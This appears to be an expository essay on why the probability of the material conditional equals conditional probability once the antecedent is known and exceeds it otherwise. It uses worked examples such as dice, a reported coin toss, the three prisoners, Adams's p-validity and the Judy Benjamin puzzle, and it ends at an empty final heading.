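# Why the Material Conditional and Conditional Probability Agree When the Antecedent Is Known and Diverge Otherwise

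## "Not-e or h", "h given e" and the gap between them

The material conditional and conditional probability are the two standard ways to make "if e, then h" precise, where e is the antecedent and h is the consequent. The material conditional, written e ⊃ h, is a proposition of logic that is false when e is true and h is false, and true in every other case. Conditional probability, written P(h|e), is a number that gives the probability of h on the supposition that e. In discussions of evidence, e is the evidence and h is the hypothesis it is used to assess.

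People often treat the probability of the material conditional, "not-e or h", and the probability of h given e as two notations for the probability of "h if e". The two are equal for anyone who is certain of e. For anyone who thinks e is possible but not certain, the material conditional is usually more probable. The difference is P(not-e) × P(not-h | e), which is zero only when h is certain given e.

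### The material conditional

Two propositions, each true or false, allow four combinations. The material conditional has a value in each of them:

| Row | e | h | e ⊃ h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | **false** |
| 3 | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true |

For one throw of a fair die, let e be "the throw is even" and h be "the throw is a six". A six falls in row 1, a two or a four in row 2, and the odd numbers in row 4. Row 3 is empty because no throw is both odd and a six.

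"Not-e or h" is true when at least one of its two parts is true. Not-e is true in rows 3 and 4, and h is true in rows 1 and 3, so the whole expression is true in rows 1, 3 and 4 and false in row 2. "Not both e and not-h" is also false only in row 2, because that is the only row where e is true and h is false. So e ⊃ h, "not-e or h" and "not both e and not-h" have the same value in every row, and for the purposes of logic and probability they are one proposition. This equivalence is a matter of definition, and *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl, 2025) introduces its implication arrow as shorthand for the "not … or" form.

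Philosophers still dispute whether the ordinary word "if" means the same thing. The equivalence thesis is the view that "if e, h", in the indicative mood, is true exactly when e ⊃ h is true. One argument for it supposes that "if" is truth-functional, meaning that the truth values of the parts settle the truth value of the whole, as they do for "and". There are sixteen ways to fill the last column of a four-row table, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) explains why only the column above could serve for "if". Row 2 has to be false, because otherwise one could not safely infer h from "if e, h" and e (modus ponens). The other three rows have to be true at least some of the time. "If it's a square, it has four sides", said of a figure that nobody has seen, is true whether the figure turns out to be a square, a rectangle or a triangle. If "if" is truth-functional,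 a row that is true some of the time is true all of the time.

Opponents of the equivalence thesis deny that the truth values of e and h settle whether the conditional is true. Suppose someone warns a visitor that if she touches a certain wire she will get a shock, and she leaves it alone. By the truth table, the warning was true because she did not touch the wire, but opponents say its truth depends on whether the wire was live. Paul Grice defended the thesis by holding that such conditionals are true and only misleading to assert. Gheorghiu (2026), in *In Defence of the Material Conditional*, defends a narrower claim, that the material conditional captures "lawlike" conditionals, those that mean "h whenever e". His example, from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, is "If the barometer needle falls, then there will be a storm". This describes a general pattern, so it remains true on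 a day when the needle is steady.

The main rival to the equivalence thesis starts from a remark Frank Ramsey made in 1929. He wrote that when two people argue over "If p, will q?" and both are in doubt about p, they are "fixing their degrees of belief in q given p". On this suppositional view, a person's degree of belief in "if e, h" is their degree of belief in h on the supposition that e, which is the conditional probability of h given e.

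### Probability on a supposition

A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The four rows of the table form a partition, and so do these three propositions: e and h; e and not-h; not-e. The probabilities of the propositions in any partition, whether chances or degrees of belief, must add up to 1.

Suppose a person gives 40% to "e and h", 10% to "e and not-h" and 50% to not-e. To find her conditional probability for h given e, strike out not-e and look at what is left. Of the remaining 50 points, 40 go to h, so P(h|e) is 80%. In general

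P(h|e) = P(e and h) / P(e),

provided that P(e) is not zero. Multiplying both sides by P(e) gives the rule that Bayes needed, P(e and h) = P(e)P(h|e). If 70% of the balls in an urn are red, and 60% of the red ones have a black spot, then a ball drawn at random is red and spotted with probability 60% of 70%, or 42%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* reads the number as a proportion: among the possible states of affairs in which e is true, h is true in this share of them.

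Supposing e is different from learning it. P(h|e) describes a person's opinions now, while e may still be in doubt. Conditionalization connects those opinions with later ones. Under this rule, someone who learns e and nothing more should take her old P(h|e) as her new probability for h. The condition "nothing more" is needed because e may be only part of what she learns. Someone who glimpses a two on the die learns that the throw was even, but she also learns that it was a two, so 1/3 would be the wrong probability for her to give to a six.

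### Two senses of support

The prior probability of h, P(h), is its probability before one takes e into account, and the posterior probability, P(h|e), is its probability afterwards. Saying that e "supports" h can mean either that the posterior probability is high or that e has raised the probability of h, so that P(h|e) − P(h) is positive. If that difference is negative, e countersupports h. Earman and Salmon distinguish the two senses of support in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*.

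The die example shows the difference between the two senses. The prior probability of a six is 1/6 and its posterior probability, given an even throw, is 1/3, so evenness raises the probability of a six by 1/6 but still leaves a six less likely than not. Evenness lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3, which is still fairly high. Whenever the hypothesis entails the evidence, as "six" entails "even", the posterior is the prior divided by P(e), so it cannot be lower than the prior. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, describe this general fact as a common illustration of how probability might justify learning from experience.

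*Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* describes a family of accounts, called Evidential Support Theory, on which a conditional is acceptable only if the probability of the consequent given the antecedent is high and is also higher than the consequent's probability alone. On these accounts, "if it's even, it's a six" fails because 1/3 is too low. "If it's even, it's not a six" also fails, even for someone who counts 2/3 as high, because evenness lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3.

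### The size of the gap

The probability of the material conditional follows from the table. Since e ⊃ h is false in row 2 and nowhere else,

P(e ⊃ h) = 1 − P(e and not-h).

One can also add up the rows in which it is true. Rows 3 and 4 together are simply not-e, and row 1 is "e and h". These exclude each other, so their probabilities add, and Bayes's rule rewrites the second of them:

P(e ⊃ h) = P(not-e) + P(e and h) = P(not-e) + P(e)P(h|e).

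Now subtract P(h|e). Because P(e) = 1 − P(not-e), the term P(e)P(h|e) equals P(h|e) − P(not-e)P(h|e), and the subtraction leaves

P(e ⊃ h) − P(h|e) = P(not-e) − P(not-e)P(h|e) = P(not-e)[1 − P(h|e)].

Given e, either h or not-h must hold, so the expression in square brackets is P(not-h|e). Hence

**the gap = P(not-e) × P(not-h|e).**

For the die, "not even, or a six" is false only when the throw is a two or a four, so P(e ⊃ h) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. One of the three even numbers is six, so P(h|e) = 1/3. The gap is therefore 1/3. The formula gives the same value, since an odd throw has probability 1/2, an even throw has probability 2/3 of not being a six, and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

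Neither factor can be negative, so the material conditional is never less probable than h given e. The two are equal only when one of the factors is zero, which means that P(e) = 1 or P(h|e) = 1. Otherwise the material conditional is more probable. (If P(e) = 0, the material conditional is certain but P(h|e) is undefined, so there is nothing to compare.) The *Indicative Conditionals* entry reaches the same result by comparing how far each number falls short of 1. The material conditional falls short by P(e and not-h), and the conditional probability by P(e and not-h) divided by P(e). Dividing a positive number by a positive number less than 1 makes it larger, so the conditional probability falls further short.

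Nobody disputes that the probability of the material conditional normally exceeds the conditional probability, but scholars disagree about who discovered this. Dorn (1992), in *Popper's Laws of the Excess of the Probability of the Conditional*, credits Karl Popper with the discovery in 1938. Rott (2022), in *A Formula Which I Derived Many Years Ago*, argues that Popper's claim to priority should be rejected and that, if anyone deserves the credit, George Boole and Hans Reichenbach do.

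In the equation P(e ⊃ h) = P(not-e) + P(e)P(h|e), the probability of the material conditional is a weighted average of 1 and P(h|e), where the weight on 1 is the probability that e is false. The more doubtful e is, the closer the average moves to 1, however e and h are related. For example, suppose a die can be loaded to make even throws more or less likely, while two, four and six stay equally likely among themselves. The probability of a six given an even throw is then always 1/3.

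| Probability of an even throw | Probability of "not even, or a six" | Probability of a six given an even throw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.933 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| 0.50 (fair die) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| 0.99 | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.007 |
| 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |

The connection between being even and being a six is the same in every line, yet the probability of the material conditional falls from 0.933 to 0.333. The last lines also show that the two numbers converge gradually as P(e) approaches 1. The gap cannot exceed P(not-e), so a person who is 99% sure of e can use either number and be off by at most one percentage point.

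The other condition for equality, P(h|e) = 1, does not depend on how probable e is. If the propositions are swapped, so that e is "six" and h is "even", then "e and not-h" is impossible and both probabilities are 1, although a six has only a 1/6 chance of turning up. This partly explains why the material conditional works so well in mathematics, where people normally assert "if e, h" after proving that e without h cannot happen. It also bears on Gheorghiu's defence. He counts a lawlike conditional as true when it follows from a background theory, meaning that the theory rules out e without h. For someone certain of the theory, P(h|e) is 1 and the two measures are equal. His examples are therefore cases where the measures agree anyway, and they leave open which one suits a conditional like "if it's even, it's a six", which no theory of dice guarantees.

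### What happens to the cases where e is false

The gap comes entirely from how we treat the cases in which e is false. We count them all as successes when calculating P(e ⊃ h), but exclude them when calculating P(h|e). With the fair die, the three odd throws and the six all make the material conditional true, so its probability is 4/6. The conditional probability is 1/3, because only the three even throws are considered and one of them is a six.

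The same difference appears in the fair prices of bets. Suppose one ticket pays $6 if the throw is odd or a six. It wins on four of the six outcomes, so its fair price is $4. A second ticket, on "a six, if the throw is even", pays $6 for a six and nothing for a two or a four, and the bookmaker refunds it if the throw is odd. Its fair price is $2, because on average the buyer gets back $1 from the chance of a six and $1 from the chance of a refund. As fractions of the prize, the prices are 2/3 and 1/3. *Probability for Trivalent Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2024) bases its account of ordinary "if" on refundable bets. On that account, a conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false, just as a refunded bet is neither won nor lost.

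Calabrese (2021), in *Deduction with uncertain conditionals*, makes a similar diagnosis. With only two truth values, he argues, anything that is not false must be true, so a false premise makes the conditional true. He thinks this is harmless in reasoning about what is certain but badly distorts conditional probabilities, and he adds a third category, "inapplicable", for cases where the premise is false. The arithmetic does not depend on accepting a third truth value. A defender of the equivalence thesis can agree that P(e ⊃ h) is 2/3 for the die and insist that this is the probability of "if it's even, it's a six", but she must then reject the suppositional view's answer of 1/3.

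Some of the confusion may come from the vocabulary. Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, held that every statement of probability contains an "if", stated or implied. For example, *if* we cast a die, the probability of a certain face is 1/6. He therefore gave probability the logical form of an implication and called it the "probability implication". The name can lead readers to mistake P(h|e) for the probability of the implication e ⊃ h. Reichenbach himself did not make this mistake, if Rott is right that he knew the difference between the two numbers.

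Crupi and Iacona (2021), in *Probability, Evidential Support, and the Logic of Conditionals*, describe how conditional probability displaced the material conditional as the widely accepted analysis of "if", and propose evidential support as its replacement. The best defence of the material conditional is that its probability equals the conditional probability once the antecedent is known. Someone who has learned only that a fair die landed even gives probability 1/3 to a six and 1/3 to "not even, or a six", and the same equality holds for any e and h. If she only wants to know how probable h is now, she can calculate either number. It is much less clear that this agreement also justifies using P(e ⊃ h), calculated while e was still in doubt, to forecast what she should think of h on learning e, or to measure how well e supports h. For the die, that earlier number was 2/3, twice the probability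 of a six given an even throw.

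## A reported coin toss, in which e becomes known

A reported coin toss shows that the probability of the material conditional and the conditional probability become equal once the evidence is known. A fair coin lands where a listener cannot see it, and a friend who can see it tells her "heads" or "tails". She gives probability 0.6 to his reporting truthfully, 0.2 to his always saying "heads", and 0.2 to his always saying "tails". Which of these he does is independent of how the coin lands. Let e be "he says heads" and h be "it landed heads".

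| Friend's habit | Coin | He says | Probability before he speaks | Probability after he says "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports truly | heads | "heads" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reports truly | tails | "tails" | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always says heads | heads | "heads" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Always says heads | tails | "heads" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Always says tails | heads | "tails" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always says tails | tails | "tails" | 0.1 | 0 |

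Before he speaks, the probability that he says "heads" is 0.5, and the probability that he says "heads" and the coin landed heads is 0.4. So P(h|e) is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The material conditional "he doesn't say heads, or it landed heads" is false only if the coin landed tails and the friend is one who always says "heads". That case has probability 0.1, so P(e ⊃ h) is 0.9, which is 0.1 higher than P(h|e).

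Then he says "heads", and she conditionalizes by striking out the three cases in which he says "tails" and doubling the probabilities of the rest. Doubling preserves the ratios among the remaining cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, this seems right because the evidence is true in all of those cases and so cannot favour one over another. The probability of heads is now 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The material conditional still fails only when a friend who always says "heads" is looking at tails. That case now has probability 0.2, so the material conditional also has probability 0.8.

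She could have worked out both possible outcomes in advance. If he said "tails", e would be false and the material conditional certain. If he said "heads", the conditional's probability would be 0.8. The two reports were equally likely, and 0.9 is the average of 1 and 0.8, so neither report could have left her at 0.9. P(h|e) was 0.8 from the start, which matched her probability for heads after he said "heads". That report raised the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowered that of the material conditional, and Karl Popper and David Miller based an argument against induction on such decreases.

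### Why the two numbers must meet

The agreement at 0.8 does not depend on the figures in the example. For any e and h, as long as P(e) is not zero,

P(e ⊃ h | e) = P(h|e).

To prove it, apply the definition of conditional probability to the left-hand side:

P(e ⊃ h | e) = P((not-e or h) and e) / P(e).

"Not-e or h" is true if not-e is true or if h is true. Given e, not-e is impossible, so "not-e or h" can be true only if h is. The numerator is therefore P(e and h), and dividing it by P(e) gives P(h|e).

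The identity is weaker evidence for the material conditional than it may appear, because it also holds for any other proposition that is true in the same e-cases as h, whatever happens when e is false. Before the report, "he says heads and it landed heads" had probability 0.4, "it landed heads" had 0.5, "he says heads if and only if it landed heads" had 0.8, and the material conditional had 0.9. After the report, all four have probability 0.8. Nobody would read "if e, h" as "e and h" just because "e and h" has the right probability once e is certain.

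The material conditional e ⊃ h is the weakest proposition that yields h when combined with e, because any proposition that does so must rule out "e and not-h" and therefore entail e ⊃ h. This explains why the material conditional is enough for modus ponens, but not why its probability should measure confidence in "if e, h" while e is in doubt.

### A report half heard

People are often still unsure whether e is true after getting some evidence about it. Suppose the friend calls out across a noisy room and the listener becomes 90% sure that he said "heads". If what she hears is evidence only about which word he said, she has no reason to change her opinion of the coin given either word, so P(h|e) stays at 0.8 and the probability of heads given that he said "tails" stays at 0.2. Revising the probability of e while holding such conditional probabilities fixed is called Jeffrey conditioning,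 after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It becomes ordinary conditionalization when the new probability of e is 1.

| P(e): he said "heads" | P(e ⊃ h) | P(h\|e) | P(h): it landed heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

P(e ⊃ h) is 1 − 0.2 × P(e) throughout, so each extra point of confidence in e lowers the probability of the material conditional by a fifth of a point, while the probability of heads rises. The two columns meet at 0.80 when e is certain. A listener who is 90% sure that he said "heads" is close to that point, with 0.82 for the material conditional and 0.74 for heads. At 10% the two are far apart. She then has strong grounds for thinking that the coin landed tails, yet the material conditional is almost certain, mostly because she thinks he said "tails".

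### When e is not all that she learns

Conditionalization applies only when the listener learns e and nothing more. Suppose that as the friend says "heads", someone who knows him well whispers that he always says heads. Two equally probable cases remain, one with the coin heads and one with it tails, so the probability of heads is 1/2. The material conditional is false in the tails case, so its probability is also 1/2. If the whisper had been that he always reports truthfully, both probabilities would be 1.

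The two quantities still agree, though no longer at 0.8. The proof above holds for any total evidence k that includes e. Since k rules out not-e, P(e ⊃ h | k) = P(h|k). But P(h|k) equals the old P(h|e) only if the rest of k makes no difference to h. An argument that relies only on the two numbers agreeing can therefore survive extra evidence, but one that relies on the forecast cannot.

The extra evidence can be less obvious than a whisper. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer discusses the old puzzle of the three prisoners. Art, Bob and Carl know that one of them will be executed, and Art gives each a probability of 1/3. He persuades the guard, who may not reveal Art's own fate, to name one prisoner who will be released, and the guard names Carl. Let e be "Carl will be released" and h "Art will be executed". P(h|e) is 1/2, and naming Bob would also have raised the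 probability of h to 1/2, so Art seems to have made his own death more likely merely by getting an answer.

Shafer argues that Art should condition on everything he has learned, including the fact that the guard *said* Carl would be released. The guard has to name Carl if Bob is to die, but can name either Bob or Carl if Art is to die. If he chooses evenly in that case, he is twice as likely to name Carl when Bob is the victim as when Art is, so Art's probability of execution is still 1/3. The material conditional "Carl will not be released, or Art will be executed" is false only if Bob is to die, so its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. This again equals the new probability of h, and is below the 1/2 expected from the old P(h|e).

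The size of the forecast's error depends on how the guard chooses whom to name. If he names Carl whenever he can, his answer has the same chance under either remaining possibility, and 1/2 is correct. If he names Carl only when he must, then once he has named Carl, Bob is certainly the victim and Art is safe. According to the general condition in Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities*, conditioning on the bare proposition is right when the chance of being told it is the same in every possibility in which it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds rather infrequently. The coin example avoids the problem because e is the friend's saying "heads", rather than the proposition that the coin landed heads, and because the listener has probabilities for the friend's habits. Shafer concludes that Art has no good Bayesian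 argument if he has no idea how the guard chooses.

Frank Jackson's well-known defence of the equivalence thesis missed the same distinction. He holds that "if e, h" has the truth conditions of e ⊃ h, but that a speaker who asserts it also signals that her belief in e ⊃ h is "robust" with respect to e. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicative conditionals, he first explained this as meaning that she would not give up the belief on learning e. He took that to amount to a high P(e ⊃ h | e), which by the identity is a high P(h|e). Someone who believes e ⊃ h only because she doubts e does not have a robust belief, because on learning e she would give up e ⊃ h rather than infer h.

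David Lewis gave an awkward case, "If Reagan worked for the KGB, I'll never find out." The conditional probability is high, since a spy of that rank would be well hidden. But nobody could learn the antecedent and then infer the consequent, because learning the antecedent makes the consequent false. The evidence would be "Reagan worked for the KGB, and I know it", and on that evidence h and e ⊃ h both have probability zero. Jackson later defined robustness as a high P(e ⊃ h | e), without mentioning what the speaker would think after learning e. This repairs the definition, but whether a conditional is assertable now depends directly on conditional probability. Dorothy Edgington, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, asks why the truth table is still needed.

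### Heads given the report, and a report that guarantees heads

A listener who has heard "heads" might ask how probable it is that the report settles the matter, rather than how probable heads is. Bjorndahl proposes a semantics for implication that captures a kind of "meaning entailment". For the coin, such an implication would hold only if the meaning of the friend's word, given his habit, ensures that the coin landed heads. The word does ensure this if he reports truthfully, but if he always says "heads", she learns nothing about the coin from it.

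After the report, the probability that it guarantees heads is 0.6. This equals her probability, before he spoke, that he was truthful, because a truthful friend had an even chance of saying "heads", as did the other two types taken together. The probability of heads is higher, at 0.8. The extra 0.2 is the probability that the friend always says heads and the coin happened to land heads. In that case e and h are both true, so the material conditional is true, but he would have said the same if the coin had landed tails. A guarantee makes the material conditional true by ruling out "e and not-h", but a lucky match like this also makes it true, so "h is true, given e" is weaker than "e guarantees h".

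Shafer had long used the same kind of number as a measure of belief. In his example, Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. He has found witnesses like her reliable nine times in ten, so her testimony gives him a 0.9 degree of belief that a tree fell. He leaves the other 0.1 uncommitted rather than assigning it to "no tree fell", because an unreliable witness may still be right. Treated the same way, the coin report gives 0.6 to heads and nothing to tails, and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The listener gets 0.8 for heads by splitting that 0.4 evenly, which she can do because she knows that the coin is fair.

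Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, calls such numbers "probabilities of provability" and asks why anyone should want them. He argues that a technician testing a circuit wants the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that it *must* be faulty for lack of another explanation. He seems to be right about the coin. A ticket that costs 70 cents and pays $1 on heads is a good buy at 0.8 and a bad one at 0.6, and over many such tosses the listener would make money by buying. Shafer answers that he does not prefer these numbers to direct probabilities, but that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing direct probability. Betty's case is a fair example, because there is no obvious figure for how often trees have fallen when unreliable people say so.

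Pearl also found the identity in expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. Their builders often coded "if e then h" as the material conditional and attached a weight to it, such as 0.9. Pearl grants that this has some merit, because adding the information that e is true correctly returns a belief of 0.9 in h. But it fails while e is unknown. Suppose the rules are "if e then h" with weight 0.9 and "if not-e then h" with weight 0.7. Learning e would give a belief of 0.9 in h, and learning not-e would give 0.7, so by common sense the belief should be at least 0.7 before either is learned. The coded rules give 0.63, because the program needs both conditionals to prove h without knowing whether e is true, and it multiplies their weights. If 0.9 and 0.7 are conditional probabilities, the probability of h lies between 0.7 and 0.9 however probable e is.

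## Two balls in a bag, and the step from "either, or" to "if not, then"

Suppose someone knows that a bag holds two balls, x and y, and that at least one is red, but knows nothing else about their colours. She can conclude that if x is not red, y is, even though she doesn't know whether x is red. This inference is the strongest argument for the equivalence thesis.

Let e be "x is not red" and h be "y is red". She knows that x is red or y is red, which is the material conditional e ⊃ h, and this is enough for her to be sure of "if e, h". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicative conditionals explains why this is awkward for the view that "if e, h" takes more to be true than e ⊃ h does. On that view, "if x is not red, y is" could be false in some cases where x is red, just as the warning about the electric wire could be false although nobody touched it. Her information excludes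 only the case in which neither ball is red, so she should still have some doubt about the conditional, but intuitively she should have none.

Conditional probability handles the case as well as the material conditional does. Suppose she begins by giving each ball probability 1/2 of being red, independently of the other. When she learns that at least one is red, she strikes out the last row of the table and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

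| x | y | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| red | not red | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| not red | red | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| not red | not red | 1/4 | 0 |

Before she learns this, P(e ⊃ h) is 3/4 and P(h|e) is 1/2. Afterwards both are 1, because in the only remaining case where x is not red, y is red. In the coin example the two probabilities became equal because e became certain, but here P(e) is only 1/3, and they become equal because e without h is now impossible. The example therefore counts against truth conditions stronger than those of e ⊃ h, but it does not favour the material conditional over the suppositional view, since on both views she is certain that if x is not red, y is.

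### When "at least one is red" is only probable

Now suppose she thinks x is red with probability 0.95 and y is red with probability 0.2, again independently. The probability that neither ball is red is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so she is 96% sure that at least one is. But if she supposes that x is not red, her probability for y stays the same, so P(h|e) is 0.2. She is nearly certain of "x is red or y is red" but should think "if x is not red, y is" rather unlikely. Almost all her confidence in the disjunction came from her belief that x is red, which she sets aside when she supposes that it is not.

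The size of the drop follows from a simple rule. Call the uncertainty of a proposition 1 minus its probability, and the uncertainty of h given e 1 minus P(h|e). As the earlier comparison of how far the two numbers fall short of 1 showed,

**uncertainty of h given e = uncertainty of (e ⊃ h) / P(e).**

In the example, this is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. The next table keeps the probability of the disjunction at 0.96 and changes only the probability that x is not red.

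| P(e): x is not red | Uncertainty of "x or y is red" | Uncertainty of h given e | P(h\|e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row she is 96% sure that at least one ball is red, and certain that if x is not red, y is not red either. The original argument relied on the special case where the uncertainty of the disjunction is exactly zero, so that dividing it by P(e) leaves it at zero however improbable e is.

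### Adams's test for uncertain premises

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out which arguments remain safe when the premises are uncertain. He started from a theorem about ordinary valid arguments, those whose conclusion must be true if the premises are. It states that the uncertainty of the conclusion, meaning its probability of being false, cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their probabilities of being false.

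In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) illustrates the theorem with a student who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He meets Bright hurrying away from the lecture hall and infers that Dullard will lecture. If he is 99% sure of each premise, he must be at least 98% sure of his conclusion. The guarantee weakens as the number of premises grows. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each premise of the form "this ticket won't win" is nearly certain, but together they entail that no ticket will win, which is false.

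Adams extended the theorem into a test for arguments that contain conditionals, taking the uncertainty of "if e, h" to be the uncertainty of h given e. An inference passes if no assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* calls this p-validity and contrasts it with strict validity, which requires only that the conclusion be certain whenever all the premises are. The two standards agree on arguments without conditionals. The step from "x or y is red" to "if x is not red, y is" is strictly valid, but it fails Adams's test because the premise can have uncertainty 0.04 while the conclusion has uncertainty 0.8.

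Adams's test also shows where a second argument for the equivalence thesis fails. "x or y is red" and "x is not red" together entail "y is red". Conditional proof, a standard rule of logic, allows one to move a premise into an "if" clause, which yields "x or y is red; therefore, if x is not red, y is". The two-premise argument passes Adams's test, but in the example its premises have uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.95. These add up to 0.99, so the theorem guarantees only that y is red with probability at least 0.01. Conditional proof removes the second premise, along with its uncertainty of 0.95, so the conclusion seems to rest only on a premise that is 96% probable.

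### Why the step usually seems safe

People often infer "if x is not red, y is" from "x or y is red", and they seldom go wrong. Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, explains this by noting that the inference can fail only when the first half of the disjunction is itself highly probable. The division rule gives the same result. Suppose "x or y is red" has uncertainty 0.04, and the probability that y is red given that x is not is at most one half. Then the probability that x is not red is at most 0.08, so x is red with probability at least 0.92. Someone this confident would normally just say that x is red. Saying "x or y is red" would mislead her listeners, as Grice also held, so a listener can usually assume that she has other grounds for the disjunction, in which case the inference is a good one.

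The step from "either, or" to "if not, then" can fail when someone infers the disjunction from one of its halves. Adams imagines that John will arrive on the 10 o'clock plane. It follows that he will arrive on the 10 o'clock or the 11 o'clock plane, and from this it seems to follow that if he is not on the 10 o'clock plane, he will be on the 11 o'clock. But John may have sent a telegram saying that he will be on the 10 o'clock plane, and that if he isn't, he will take the one at 2. The logician C. I. Lewis had noticed that these two steps lead to a paradox of the material conditional, in which "if not-p, q" follows from p alone. To avoid the paradox, one must reject one of the steps or deny that they can be chained. Adams rejects the second step. The first is harmless because a disjunction is never less probable than either of its halves.

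Further information can also undo an inference that was reasonable at first. Suppose one person says that either Dr. A or Dr. B will attend a patient, and a listener concludes that if Dr. A doesn't, Dr. B will. Then a second person, who knows more, says that Dr. B will not attend. The listener should now give up the conditional, although neither speaker has contradicted it. She now believes the disjunction only because she thinks Dr. A will attend, so she has no reason to believe it on the supposition that he won't. According to Adams, whenever an inference fails in this way, learning the antecedent would force the speaker to withdraw a premise. In the example of the balls, learning that x is not red would lower the probability of "x or y is red" from 0.96 to 0.2.

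Robert Stalnaker accepts that the step is invalid but calls it a "reasonable inference". On his theory, "if e, h" is true when h is true in the possible situation most like the actual one in which e is true. Which situation counts as most similar depends on what the speakers have ruled out. Once they have ruled out "neither is red", the most similar situation in which x is not red must be one in which y is red, so the conditional is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on indicative conditionals objects that this explains only the case of certainty. Someone who is 95% sure that at least one ball is red, and 50% sure that x is, should be 90% sure that if x is not red, y is, because the 5% chance that neither is red is a tenth of the 50% chance that x is not red. She has not ruled out "neither is red", so Stalnaker's explanation does not apply to her, whereas Adams's division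 rule covers both her case and the case of certainty.

### Learning "if e, h"

When the woman with the bag learned that at least one ball was red, the probability that x was not red fell from 1/2 to 1/3. Some such fall nearly always happens when someone conditionalizes on a material conditional. The new probability of e is P(e and h) divided by P(e ⊃ h), which can be written as

new P(e) = P(e) × P(h|e) / P(e ⊃ h).

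Learning e ⊃ h multiplies the probability of e by P(h|e)/P(e ⊃ h), which is less than 1 whenever P(h|e) and P(e ⊃ h) differ. So learning e ⊃ h lowers the probability of e unless e was already certain or already made h certain.

For the balls, this seems right if a friend has looked at both and reports that at least one is red, since that is some evidence that x is red. If the friend has looked only at y, and the listener knows this, she learns from the same report that y is red but learns nothing about x, so she should keep P(e) at 1/2. As with the three prisoners, she has to take into account how the report came about.

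In one well-known puzzle, the fall in the antecedent's probability looks wrong. Van Fraassen posed it in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), taking its heroine, Judy Benjamin, from the film *Private Benjamin*. She and her patrol are lost during war games. Half of the area belongs to the Red Army and half to her own Blue Army, and each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters Company area.

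Let e be "she is in Red territory" and h "she is in a Headquarters Company area". The message raises P(h|e) from 1/2 to 3/4 and seems to have no bearing on e, so P(e) should apparently stay at 1/2. Judy cannot simply conditionalize on e ⊃ h, because that would rule out the Red Second Company area, which the officer thinks possible. One proposal is that she should adopt the probabilities that fit the message and differ least from her old ones, as measured by relative information. Van Fraassen favoured this rule because it agrees with conditionalization and with Jeffrey conditioning wherever those apply. But in Judy's case it lowers the probability of Red territory to about 0.47, so learning where she probably is if she is in Red territory makes her more confident that she is on friendly ground. Van Fraassen remarked that she seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking.

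The probability of Red territory falls to 0.42 if the officer's figure is 7/8, and approaches 1/3 as the figure approaches 1. At exactly 1, the message amounts to "not in the Red Second Company area", which is e ⊃ h. Conditionalizing on that also gives 1/3, by the same arithmetic as for the two balls. In a footnote, Van Fraassen credits this observation to P. M. Williams and suggests that it may count in favour of the rule. If the probability of Red territory must be 1/3 when the officer is certain, and should change smoothly with his figure, it has to start falling before the figure reaches 1.

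Relative information is only one way of measuring how far probabilities have moved. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, give formulas for several measures that all agree with Jeffrey conditioning. For Judy they yield these probabilities of being in Red territory:

| Officer's figure for P(h\|e) | Inverse relative information | Hellinger distance | Relative information | Chi-squared |
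|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 7/8 | 0.500 | 0.454 | 0.422 | 0.390 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.346 | 0.338 |
| 1 (conditionalizing on e ⊃ h) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Inverse relative information averages over the old probabilities, while relative information averages over the new ones. Of the four, only inverse relative information keeps the probability of Red territory at 1/2 for every figure short of certainty.

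### Should the probability of e stay where it was?

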